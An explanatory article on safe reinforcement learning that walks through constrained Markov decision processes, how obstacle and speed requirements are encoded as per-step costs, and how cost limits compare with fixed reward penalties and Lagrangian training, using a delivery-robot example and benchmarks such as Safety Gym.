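# Expressing physical safety requirements as expected-cost constraints in reinforcement learning

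## How does a safety requirement enter a reinforcement learning problem?

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A machine that moves in the physical world usually has to meet safety requirements as well. For example, a robot must not hit people or furniture, and a car must not exceed the speed limit. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to build such requirements into the learning problem. The most common approach is to assign a number, called the cost, to whatever is unsafe and require the expected total cost to stay under a limit.

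Suppose a delivery robot has to drive past a crate. At each time step, the robot is in some *state*, which includes its position, its speed and the crate's position, and it takes an *action*, such as braking or steering left. The next state depends on the current state and action, and partly on chance, since wheels slip and motors respond unevenly. A *policy* is the rule that the agent, here the robot, uses to choose an action in each state. The rule can be random, so a policy might brake with probability 0.7 and steer with probability 0.3 in the same state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to the end, and it has $T+1$ time steps, numbered 0 to $T$. The robot's episodes last 100 steps, so $T = 99$.

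After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has tied to the task, for instance to progress towards the delivery point. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Since chance plays a part in every episode, the same policy earns different returns on different runs, and learning algorithms therefore compare policies by their *expected* return: the average over all the episodes a policy might produce, with each episode weighted by its probability. A policy that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth has an expected return of 9, although no episode ever earns 9. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the policy, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ for the expectation,

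$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right].$$

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the probabilities of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Many papers let the process run forever and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below 1, to keep the infinite sum of rewards finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at step 50 counts for about 0.61 of the same reward at step 0. The delivery robot's episodes end after 100 steps, so discounting is unnecessary.

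### Adding a cost limit

Nothing in a Markov decision process represents safety, unless the designer works it into the reward, say by subtracting a penalty for hitting the crate. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps safety in a separate account. The designer marks some states as the *unsafe set*, here the states in which the robot touches the crate, and every step now produces a cost $c_t$ alongside the reward $r_t$. The simplest choice is an *indicator cost*, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one. The designer also picks a *cost limit* $d$. The problem is then

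$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d.$$

The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected total cost is at most $d$. The condition on the right is the *expected-cost constraint*, and a policy that satisfies it is a *feasible policy*. With an indicator cost, the left-hand side of the condition is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

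An exercise in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) shows how a cost limit changes which policy is best. One policy has an expected return of 90 and an expected cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the cost limit is 8. An algorithm that maximizes only reward would select the first policy. In the CMDP, the first policy is ruled out because it exceeds the cost limit, however high its return, so the second is the better choice.

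A designer with several requirements can give each its own cost function and limit, such as one pair for touching the crate and another for driving too fast. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the general problem this way, with a list of cost functions, a list of limits, and a set of feasible policies that respect every limit. It discounts costs in the same way as rewards.

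### From queues to robots

The CMDP is older than its use in robotics. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) notes its long history in stochastic control and operations research. Nearly everyone in the field cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and loss probabilities low and throughput high. One of the book's worked cases is the control of flow and service in a single-server queue. When robotics adopted the CMDP, the formula already limited an average. That makes sense for a queue, since one slow data packet does little harm if the typical packet arrives on time.

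The original solution method, linear programming, finds an optimal policy when there are few states and the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A robot with continuous sensor readings and a neural network policy meets neither condition. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues presented their algorithm as the first general-purpose method for finding such policies while keeping each successive version close to satisfying the cost limits.

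In November 2019, three OpenAI researchers proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for *safe exploration*, the problem of learning by trial and error when some of the trials are dangerous (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*). Dangerous trials rarely matter in a simulator, but the researchers expected training to move increasingly into the real world, where an agent's mistakes can injure someone. They argued that a designer should specify safety separately from task performance, and that constraints suit this purpose because engineers already think of safety as keeping a system away from hazards. They did not endorse a particular algorithm. With the paper they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot moves among things it should not touch or enter.

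The proposal probably endorsed an existing practice more than it started a new one, since Ray and colleagues described the CMDP as already the de facto standard for specifying which policies are acceptable. They also acknowledged that the CMDP defines the set of feasible policies but provides neither a method for staying inside that set during training nor an agreed way to measure how far a learning agent strays from it.

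The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) remains the standard, and Bista calls it the most common mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Gan and Mandal still described limits on expected cumulative cost as central to the field, in a paper that aims to strengthen those limits.

### Cost function and constraint function

The CMDP formula contains two functions that are easy to confuse, because the literature uses the word "constraint" for both.

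The *cost function* assigns a number to a single time step. Someone watching the delivery robot could read it off at any moment: 1 if the robot is touching the crate, 0 if it isn't. The *constraint function* assigns a number to a whole policy. In the CMDP it is the expected total cost,

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right],$$

and the cost limit $d$ applies to this number only. Nobody can read $J_c(\pi)$ off a single moment, or off a single episode, because it is an average over everything the policy might do. An engineer has to estimate it from many runs.

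Safety Gym separates the cost from the constraint. Its environments supply a cost at every step. Ray and colleagues treat the choice of constraint function as part of the algorithm and leave the choice of limit to the human designer. The same indicator cost can therefore be used in different constraints, for example to limit the average number of unsafe steps or the chance of having any unsafe step at all.

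Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use the vocabulary the same way in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They write each of seven common formulations as $f(\pi) \le 0$, where $f$, which they call the safety constraint function, takes a policy as input. For the CMDP, $f(\pi)$ is $J_c(\pi) - d$, with discounted costs in their version.

Other papers use nearly the same terms for functions that evaluate a single step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) defines "immediate-constraint functions" and requires the value of each to stay under its bound in every state the system visits. Such a value might be the temperature in a data centre just after the controller has acted. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses constraint functions $g_i(x)$, which take a single state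 $x$ and are positive when that state violates a requirement. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a constraint function indicates to the agent whether it has violated a constraint.

What it means to say that a policy "satisfies the safety constraint" depends on the setting. In the setting of Dalal and colleagues, it means that no visited state exceeded the bound. This is a *state-wise constraint*, which must hold at every time step, so safe steps cannot offset an unsafe one. In a CMDP, it means that the average total cost was at most $d$, which a policy can achieve while regularly entering states that the designer marked as unsafe.

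### Two policies and a crate

Suppose training has produced two policies for driving the delivery robot past the crate, and an indicator cost equals 1 at each step in which the robot touches the crate.

Under policy A, the robot usually passes the crate without touching it, but in 1 episode out of 20 it runs into the crate and scrapes along it for 20 steps. Under policy B, the robot turns the corner slightly too tightly and brushes the crate for exactly one step in every episode.

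| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with contact | 1 in 20 | all |
| Unsafe steps in an episode with contact | 20 | 1 |
| Expected total cost | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Collision probability | 5% | 100% |

The *collision probability* in the last row is the chance that an episode contains at least one unsafe state. Over a thousand episodes, policy A leads to about 50 collisions and policy B to 1,000, yet each policy accumulates about a thousand unsafe steps. The constraint function $J_c$ is 1 for both, so both policies are feasible if the cost limit $d$ is at least 1, and neither is feasible if it is lower.

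Wachi and colleagues list a separate formulation for each quantity. One limits the expected count of unsafe states, and the other, called a *chance constraint*, limits the probability of entering the unsafe set at any point in the episode. A chance constraint would distinguish A from B, but it is much harder to work with, which partly explains why the expected count is so widely used.

Which of the two policies is safer depends on the damage contact causes. If a single touch breaks whatever is in the crate, B is far worse. If a brush is harmless but a long scrape ruins the robot's casing, A may be worse. The expected total cost is the same for both policies, so it cannot be used to determine which is safer.

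### An every-step requirement and an average

People tend to state physical safety requirements with words like "never" and "always". Ray and colleagues open their paper with the demand that robots working with people "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring", but the optimisation problem in their experiments is the CMDP formula above, with a limit on the average number of unsafe interactions per episode. Dalal and colleagues write that an autonomous vehicle must always keep its distance from obstacles above some margin. They set aside methods that satisfy constraints only in expectation, because their applications need every visited state to be safe. Bista lists a limit on expected cost and a requirement never to leave the safe set as separate notions of safety, and places collision avoidance with the second.

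Two operations turn a requirement of that sort into the CMDP formula. The sum over $t$ merges all the steps of an episode into one total, and the expectation then averages those totals over episodes. Each operation allows a kind of offsetting that the original requirement rules out. Gan and Mandal describe how low costs early in an episode can make room for high costs later, and how low-cost episodes can balance high-cost ones. In their example, a robot reaches a narrow passage near people. Being safe on average, as calculated from its starting point, does not ensure that the robot is safe for those people once it is there.

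Other recent papers start from the same observation. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a policy can keep to its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) notes that a limit of 25 on expected episode cost allows individual episodes to exceed 25. The CMDP can still be useful for collision avoidance, because the average number of unsafe steps is surely related to the chance of a crash, and a strict enough limit on unsafe steps ought to restrain that chance. But a collision requirement covers every moment of an episode, while the constraint limits only an average, so it takes some work to establish how much of the requirement the constraint preserves.

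## How is an obstacle or a speed limit turned into a cost?

To use a safety requirement such as "do not hit the crate" in a CMDP, someone must first express it as a number that a program can compute at every step.

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, define a cost for requirements of the form "φ holds in every state of the episode", where φ is a condition that can be checked in a single state, such as the robot not touching the crate. The cost of a step is zero if φ holds in the state that follows the action, and positive otherwise. They add the cost of the starting state separately, since no action leads to it. An episode's total cost is then zero exactly when φ holds in every state.

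A total cost of zero means that the agent met the original safety requirement. How closely the cost constraint matches that requirement otherwise depends on the positive cost the designer assigns to a violation and on how far the cost limit is above zero.

### Five decisions

The designer first names the hazard, and the cost covers only what is named. A cost for touching a crate doesn't apply to touching a door frame or a person's foot. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page for the successor to Safety Gym, describes a course with eight hazardous areas and one vase. The designers attached no cost to the vase, so the robot can knock it around without penalty.

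The designer next has to express the hazard in quantities that a simulator or a sensor supplies. Here these are the distance between the robot's body and the crate, $\operatorname{dist}(s_t)$, and the robot's speed, $|v_t|$. A simulator provides exact values for both. A real robot needs a range finder or a bumper switch, and any measurement error directly affects the cost.

The third decision is the boundary of the unsafe set, which means a margin $m$ for the distance and a maximum $v_{\max}$ for the speed. The fourth is the number to charge on the unsafe side. Charging 1 there and 0 elsewhere gives the two standard encodings:

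$$c^{\text{obstacle}}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{dist}(s_t) < m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c^{\text{speed}}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |v_t| > v_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When $m$ is a few millimetres, the obstacle cost penalises practically only contact, whereas at 20 centimetres it also penalises coming close.

With an indicator cost, the cost limit is measured in steps per episode. Suppose each of the delivery robot's 100 steps lasts 0.1 seconds. A limit of 2 on the speed cost then lets the robot exceed $v_{\max}$ for an average of 0.2 seconds per ten-second episode. If an engineer later runs the controller at 20 steps per second, the same 0.2 seconds spans four steps instead of two, so the limit of 2 becomes twice as strict.

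Designers can get any of these decisions wrong, and Ray and colleagues considered the objection that constraints merely move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They replied that designers could learn costs from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that costs are easier to reuse than rewards. For example, a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. That seems right, but designers who reuse a cost function also reuse its mistakes.

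### What the benchmarks charge for

Researchers who train on a benchmark inherit its designers' decisions. Safety Gym has five kinds of things to avoid, and its source file *engine.py* sets the defaults for each.

| Object | What triggers a cost |
|---|---|
| Hazard, a flat circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | being inside the circle (default radius 0.3 m) |
| Pillar, a fixed obstacle | touching it |
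| Vase, a light block that stands for something fragile | touching it, or making it move |
| Gremlin, a moving object | touching it, or coming within 0.2 m |
| Button | pressing the wrong one |

Some of these costs depend on more than whether contact occurs. For a vase, the file sets a cost of 1 for each step of contact, plus 1 for each metre per second of the vase's speed. But another default setting, which all the benchmark tasks use, makes every cost either 0 or 1 on a given step. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues also merged the sources of cost, so a step costs 1 if it contains any unsafe interaction. A robot that stands in a hazard while pushing a vase therefore incurs the same cost as one that only stands in the hazard.

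*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection with more robots and tasks, including tasks with speed limits. The experiments in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* use episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 on an episode's total cost. In the navigation tasks, each kind of violation has its own 0-or-1 signal, and the cost of a step is the sum of these signals. The robot that stands in a hazard and pushes a vase would therefore incur 2 per step, compared with 1 in the experiments of Ray and colleagues. If only one signal is on at a time, a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in an average of 2.5% of the steps in a full-length episode.

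In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, the cost is the indicator above, equal to 1 if the robot's velocity exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The designers set the threshold at half the top speed that a robot reached after a million steps of training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm with no cost limit. For the simulated humanoid, the threshold is 1.4149, down from 2.3475 in an earlier version of the task. A threshold chosen this way forces the trade-off between speed and cost that a benchmark needs, but it is unrelated to the speed at which a robot would hurt somebody.

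The paper by Ji and colleagues instead describes the cost as the magnitude of the velocity. Taken literally, this would be a different requirement. The sum of a robot's speed over equal time steps is proportional to the distance it travels, so a limit on that sum would cap the distance without limiting the top speed. The paper's wording is probably imprecise, since the documentation and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* both use the indicator.

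### A touch and a crash

Suppose the delivery robot rolls into the crate at 0.1 m/s in one episode and at 5 m/s in another, and both contacts last a single step. The indicator cost is 1 in both episodes, so they count equally toward the constraint, even though the faster robot hits the crate with 2,500 times as much kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed.

The costs can even be in the wrong order. If the slow robot leans on the crate for a second, the contact lasts ten steps and costs 10, while the fast robot may bounce off at once, for a cost of 1. In a simulation, the outcome depends on how the program models contact. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) criticizes Safety Gym because objects in it do not bounce off each other realistically.

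This also affects what a policy learns. If the robot has turned a corner too fast and can no longer avoid the crate, braking would soften the impact but would not reduce an indicator cost. Braking may even increase the total cost if the robot ends up resting against the crate. The constraint therefore gives the policy no reason to brake in that situation.

An indicator cost also ignores depth, so a robot one centimetre inside a hazard circle incurs the same cost as a robot at its centre. It doesn't distinguish between the things a robot might hit either, unless the designer treats them separately. The designer can weight the costs under a single limit, say 1 for a crate and 1,000 for a person, but a policy can then offset one step of contact with a person by avoiding a thousand steps of contact with crates. Giving contact with people its own cost function and limit prevents this trade, and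 the CMDP formalism already allows multiple constraints.

### Speeding and colliding

Both encodings have the same form, but the form suits a speed limit much better than it suits a collision.

The danger of driving too fast grows roughly with how long it lasts. Each tenth-of-a-second step above $v_{\max}$ adds a little risk, and the risk ends when the robot slows down. The number of unsafe steps is therefore a fair measure of the potential harm, although it ignores how far the robot exceeds the limit. A designer might sensibly allow 2 such steps in 100, perhaps because a short overshoot at the bottom of a ramp is acceptable.

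Ray and colleagues seem to have such harms in mind when they write that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal safety risk. They also seem to have them in mind when they argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, marked by the cost limit, past which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer.

A collision does most of its harm at first contact. The first time step of contact may break what is in the crate, while the next nineteen only scratch the crate's surface. Backing away does not repair the damage. It is also hard to see a saturation point above zero, where further reductions in the collision rate would stop mattering. Cutting the rate from one in a hundred trips to one in a thousand is an improvement, and so is cutting it further to one in ten thousand.

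OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, nevertheless treats collisions as a rate. In its example, the designer of a self-driving car picks an "acceptable collision rate" and adjusts the fine for each collision until the car meets it. This can make sense for the operator of a large fleet, since some collisions will happen over millions of trips and an insurer would ask how many. But the example counts collisions, while the benchmark's indicator costs count steps. The two counts diverge when some contacts last longer than others, as they did for policies A and B.

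Whether a requirement concerns an event or a rate depends on whether the harm happens all at once or builds up over time, not on the physical variable being limited. A single time step above the speed limit can be an event if the robot is carrying a tray of glasses round a corner, and contact can be treated as a rate for a cleaning robot that brushes along a curtain.

### Grading the cost

If giving a touch and a crash the same cost is a problem, the obvious fix is to give the crash a higher cost. Belzner and Wirsing note that their method allows this, since the cost of a violation can be any positive function of the state.

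The Safety-Gymnasium documentation gives graded cost formulas for hazards and vases. In *Geom*, the cost inside a hazard is proportional to the radius minus the robot's distance from the centre, so it rises from zero at the edge to its maximum in the middle. In *FreeGeom*, the cost for a vase is proportional to its speed. With the default cost values in *engine.py* and the 0-or-1 setting switched off, a vase nudged along at 0.1 m/s costs 1.1 per step, and one knocked away at 5 m/s costs 6.

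The ordering is now right, but the ratio is still only about 5 to 1. A cost that is linear in speed understates a harm that grows with energy, and any other curve would reflect a different judgement about harm. If the cost is the excess over $v_{\max}$, thirty steps at 0.1 m/s over the limit have a total cost of 3, the same as one step at 3 m/s over. If the designer squares the excess, the totals become 0.3 and 9. The shape of the cost function therefore determines how much slight speeding a policy can trade for a brief large excess, and designers may not realize that they have set this trade-off.

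Grading also changes the meaning of the limit. With the indicator, a limit of 25 means 25 unsafe steps per episode. With the depth formula, a radius of 0.3 metres and a scale factor of 1, the cost of a step is at most 0.3. The same limit would then let the robot stay at the centre of a hazard for 83 steps per episode, or near its edge for far longer. A designer who switches from one cost to the other has to choose a new limit, which will no longer correspond to a count of unsafe steps or any other event.

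A more elaborate graded cost comes from highway driving. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, combine the distance $d$ to another vehicle with the rate $\dot d$ at which it changes:

$$\phi(s) = (\sigma + d_{\min})^n - d^n - k\,\dot d.$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the minimum distance, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are parameters that the designer tunes. A positive $\phi$ marks the state as unsafe. To see how it works, take $n = 1$, $k = 1$ second and $\sigma + d_{\min} = 5$ metres. With a steady gap of 7 metres, $\phi$ is $5 - 7 = -2$, which is safe. If the same gap is shrinking at 3 m/s, then $\dot d = -3$ and $\phi$ is $5 - 7 + 3 = 1$, which is unsafe. The cost therefore starts before contact, and earlier for a car that is approaching fast. (Why a cost at contact comes too late is a subject of its own.)

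Fischer and colleagues assign a positive cost to a step if $\phi$ is positive after it and has not fallen by a set amount. In comfortably safe states their formula gives a negative cost, which they limit to no lower than −0.1 to keep the policy from becoming highly conservative. They apply the constraint state by state, whereas in an ordinary CMDP ten very safe steps would offset one step with a cost of 1.

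### Margins and near misses

A safety margin is a simpler way to assign a cost before contact. The designer keeps the indicator but enlarges the unsafe set so that it begins 20 centimetres from the crate. A robot that strays over the line still has some room to recover, and during training the policy also learns from near misses, which are much more common than collisions.

When the cost counts steps inside a margin around the obstacle, it no longer distinguishes a near miss from a collision. Suppose that under policy C, the delivery robot passes 15 centimetres from the crate in every episode, spends three steps inside the margin and never touches anything. Under policy D, it stays outside the margin in 49 episodes out of 50, but in the remaining one it drives into the crate and spends 20 steps inside the margin. Policy C has an expected cost of 3 and policy D an expected cost of 0.4. With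 a cost limit of 1, policy C violates the CMDP's constraint even though it never collides, while policy D satisfies it despite colliding in 2% of episodes.

Two cost functions would also help here, with a fairly loose limit on steps inside the margin and a very strict one on contact. Policy C would then pass if the margin limit were 3 or more, and policy D would fail if the contact limit were low enough.

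A fixed margin can also be too narrow at high speed. At 0.1 m/s, the delivery robot takes two seconds to cross 20 centimetres, which is enough time to stop. At 5 m/s, it covers half a metre in a single step, so it can be outside the margin at one step and touching the crate at the next, without incurring a cost for coming close. A margin that works at every speed has to grow with the stopping distance, so its boundary depends on speed as well as position.

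### A smoothed indicator

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) combine a margin with a graded cost to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They want each policy to stay in the safe set for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. They first tried using that condition directly, with one number per episode recording whether all of it had been safe. Learning tended to stall, which they write is possibly because this signal is so sparse, so they returned to a cost for every step.

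Their starting point is the indicator minus a small allowance, $\varepsilon = \delta/(T+1)$, with a cost limit of 0. Over the $T+1$ steps of an episode the allowances add up to $\delta$, so without discounting this is the same as a plain indicator cost with a limit of $\delta$. They then smooth the cost on the safe side:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} -\varepsilon\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\tilde h(s_t)}\bigr) & \text{in a safe state} \\ 1 - \varepsilon & \text{in an unsafe state} \end{cases}$$

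The function $\tilde h$ measures a state's safety margin and is never negative when the state is safe. The cost is 0 when $\tilde h = 0$ and falls towards $-\varepsilon$ as $\tilde h$ grows, so safe steps earn credit that increases with the margin.

For the drone, $\delta$ is 0.05 and an episode has 1,000 steps (ten seconds at 100 steps per second). A state is unsafe if the drone is within 0.1 metres of an obstacle or of the edge of the arena. Near an obstacle, $\tilde h$ is six times the amount by which the predicted clearance exceeds that margin. The predicted clearance is the smallest one over the next half second, assuming the drone and obstacle both keep their present velocities. A step far from everything gets a credit of 0.00005, which adds up to 0.05 over a whole episode of such steps. One unsafe step has a cost of almost exactly 1, so it takes about 20 such episodes to offset it,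 ignoring discounting.

If the drone always flies with a predicted clearance of 0.1 metres, then $\tilde h = 0.6$ and each safe step earns only 45% of the full credit. Offsetting one unsafe step then takes about 44 episodes. Two policies with the same number of unsafe steps can therefore differ in whether they satisfy the constraint, depending on how close the drone flies to the obstacles the rest of the time.

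This distortion is cautious, because the smoothed cost is never lower than the unsmoothed one and therefore excludes every policy that the indicator would exclude. It also avoids the worst problem with policy C, because a drone that stays outside the unsafe set never incurs a positive cost, however close it flies. Near misses reduce the credit but cannot use up the limit by themselves.

With the 0.1-metre margin, a crash can again incur a lower cost than hovering near an obstacle, because Mestres and colleagues end an episode only on contact. In their simulation, a drone that flies straight at an obstacle at 2 m/s crosses the margin in about five steps, hits the obstacle, and incurs a cost of about 5 before the episode ends. A drone that hovers inside the margin for one second without touching anything incurs a cost of about 100, twenty times as much.

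### When the state leaves something out

Every cost so far depends only on the current step, but some requirements depend on what happened earlier. "Do not speed for more than two seconds at a stretch" needs a timer. A cost for the first contact only, which would suit a collision better than a cost for every step of contact, needs a record of whether contact has already occurred. The robot's position and speed do not provide that record, because a robot beside the crate may or may not have just hit it.

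The usual solution is to record in the state whether the robot has already touched the crate. Let $b_t$ be 0 up to and including the step when the robot first touches the crate, and 1 afterwards, and assign a cost of 1 to contact only while $b_t = 0$. An episode's total cost is then 1 if it contains a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the collision probability, which is 0.05 for policy A and 1 for policy B. The drawback is that a robot that has bumped into the crate once can keep scraping along it at no further cost.

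Software can keep such a record outside the cost function. MASA's *Cost Function*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, defines a cost function as memoryless and leaves timers and counters to a separate constraint object. The policy also needs access to the record. If only the bookkeeping program has $b_t$, the same touch can have a cost of 1 on one occasion and 0 on another, and the policy cannot distinguish the two cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tests policies that receive a similar record, the remaining fraction of the cost limit, which starts at 1 and falls by $c_t/d$ at each step.

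Memory is fairly easy to add, but a missing measurement may require new hardware. A distance sensor cannot distinguish a person from a stack of boxes, so a robot with no other sensor cannot apply a stricter limit to people. This problem is easy to miss in a simulator, because the program that computes the cost has access to everything in the scene, including what the robot cannot sense. In Safety Gym, the sensor readings for hazards are off by default, and a user who builds a new task has to switch them on. Without these readings, the robot would incur costs for circles it cannot detect. Because the layout changes with every episode, training could not teach it to steer around them.

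## How does a cost limit differ from a penalty in the reward?

A simpler alternative to a CMDP is to subtract the cost from the reward, so that the agent receives $r_t - w\,c_t$ at each step, where $w$ is a weight the designer chooses. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximize this combined reward.

In OpenAI's self-driving car example, a designer using a cost limit sets an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine for collisions until the car meets it. With a penalty, the designer fixes the fine before training, so if the car earns enough per trip, it may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines.

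### The argument against a fixed penalty

Besides the fit with safety engineering, Ray and colleagues argue that a single reward function can discourage a hazard only by weighing it against progress on the task, so the designer has to choose a weight for the penalty. They say nobody can choose it reliably, because there is no invertible map from a desired level of safety to the correct weight that a designer could check before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that even if a fixed weight produces a safe final policy, it doesn't keep the agent safe while it is still learning. They conclude that constraints solve both problems, provided that the algorithm satisfies them throughout training.

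The delivery robot example shows why the weight is hard to choose. Suppose the robot can take three routes past the crate, and each step of contact has a cost of 1.

| Route | Expected return | Expected cost | Best route if the weight $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 60 | 0 | above 20 |
| Middle | 80 | 1 | between 3.33 and 20 |
| Close | 90 | 4 | below 3.33 |

At $w = 10$, for example, the routes score 60, 70 and 50, so the robot takes the second. Every weight between 3.33 and 20 gives an expected cost of 1, but lowering the weight to just below 3.33 raises the cost to 4. A designer who wants at most 2 unsafe steps per trip could use the table to find a suitable weight, but would have to train the robot to get the table.

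The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer doubles every reward, the two thresholds become 6.67 and 40. A robot trained with $w = 5$ would then take the close route instead of the middle one, with four times as much contact. A limit of 2 would still mean two unsafe steps per trip.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument for deep learning in general and show how hard it can be to tune a weight. In one example, they needed seven full training runs to find a weight that made a neural network sparse enough without making it too sparse. In another, they required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they let the weight adjust during training, 15 of the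 20 step sizes they tried came that close. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. Neither task involved reinforcement learning, but the difficulty has the same source, since the designer wants a quantity to meet a specified level and a weight only sets how that quantity is traded off against the objective.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Many algorithms for the CMDP also work by subtracting a penalty. They are based on the *Lagrangian*, which is the expected return minus a weight times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit:

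$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is called the *Lagrange multiplier*. To see how this expression encodes the limit, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which reduces $L$ to the expected return. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore has the highest expected return among those that respect the limit, so it solves the CMDP.

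For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximizing $L$ over policies is the same as maximizing the expected total of $r_t - \lambda c_t$. This is the earlier penalized reward with $\lambda$ in place of $w$. Wachi and colleagues say expected-cost constraints are popular partly because of this close fit with ordinary reward. With discounting, the equivalence holds only if rewards and costs have the same discount factor.

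*Primal-dual training* alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, gives the usual update:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero.

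This example uses the three routes with a limit of 2, a step size of 0.5 and a starting multiplier of 0, and assumes that training always finds the best route for the current multiplier. The robot begins with the close route, whose cost of 4 exceeds the limit by 2, so the multiplier rises by 1. After four such rounds, the multiplier is 4 and the robot switches to the middle route. The cost is now 1 below the limit, so the multiplier falls to 3.5 and then to 3, where the close route is best again. From then on, the robot repeats a cycle of two rounds on the middle route and one on the close route. The average cost of this cycle is exactly 2, and the average return is 83.3.

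In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of training on an agent that had to reach a goal in a square arena with five obstacles. They required a safety level of 99.9% for each obstacle and gave each its own multiplier. The lowest multiplier was 1.128, for a round obstacle that was easy to go around, and the highest was 2.835, for a rectangle near the goal. They then trained agents using the same fixed weight for every obstacle. The agent trained with a weight of 1.128 missed the required safety level, while the one trained with 2.835 was safe but earned less reward than the agent with adjustable multipliers.

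Trying only two penalty weights, each applied to all five obstacles, is a weak test of what penalties can do. With more tuning, a designer could have given each obstacle its own weight. But even these two weights came from the constrained training run, and without that run a designer would have had to find them by trial and error.

### The same set of trade-offs

The average return of 83.3 is also the highest that any mixture of the three routes can achieve under the limit. A robot could reach it with a single random policy that chooses the middle route with probability 2/3 and the close route with probability 1/3 at the start of each trip. A weight of 3.33 would make this policy optimal too, because the middle route, the close route and any mixture of the two would then have the same score.

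This match between limits and weights holds much more generally. For any multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the highest return of any feasible policy, since a feasible policy has no excess cost to subtract. The *duality gap* is the lowest of these maxima, over all multipliers, minus that highest return. In the example, the lowest maximum, at $\lambda = 3.33$, is $80 - 3.33 \times (1 - 2) = 83.3$, so the gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every CMDP that meets two mild conditions, as long as the agent can use any policy, including random ones.

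The result can be explained with a graph that shows each policy as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis. An agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by choosing randomly between them, so the upper edge of the region never dips inward. For a weight $\lambda$, policies with equal penalized reward lie on a line of slope $\lambda$, and the best policies lie where the highest such line touches the region. Because the edge has no dips, each point on it is touched by a line of some slope, so every optimum under a limit is also an optimum under some weight. Paternain and colleagues say that limits and weights trace the same *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs in which more return always requires more cost.

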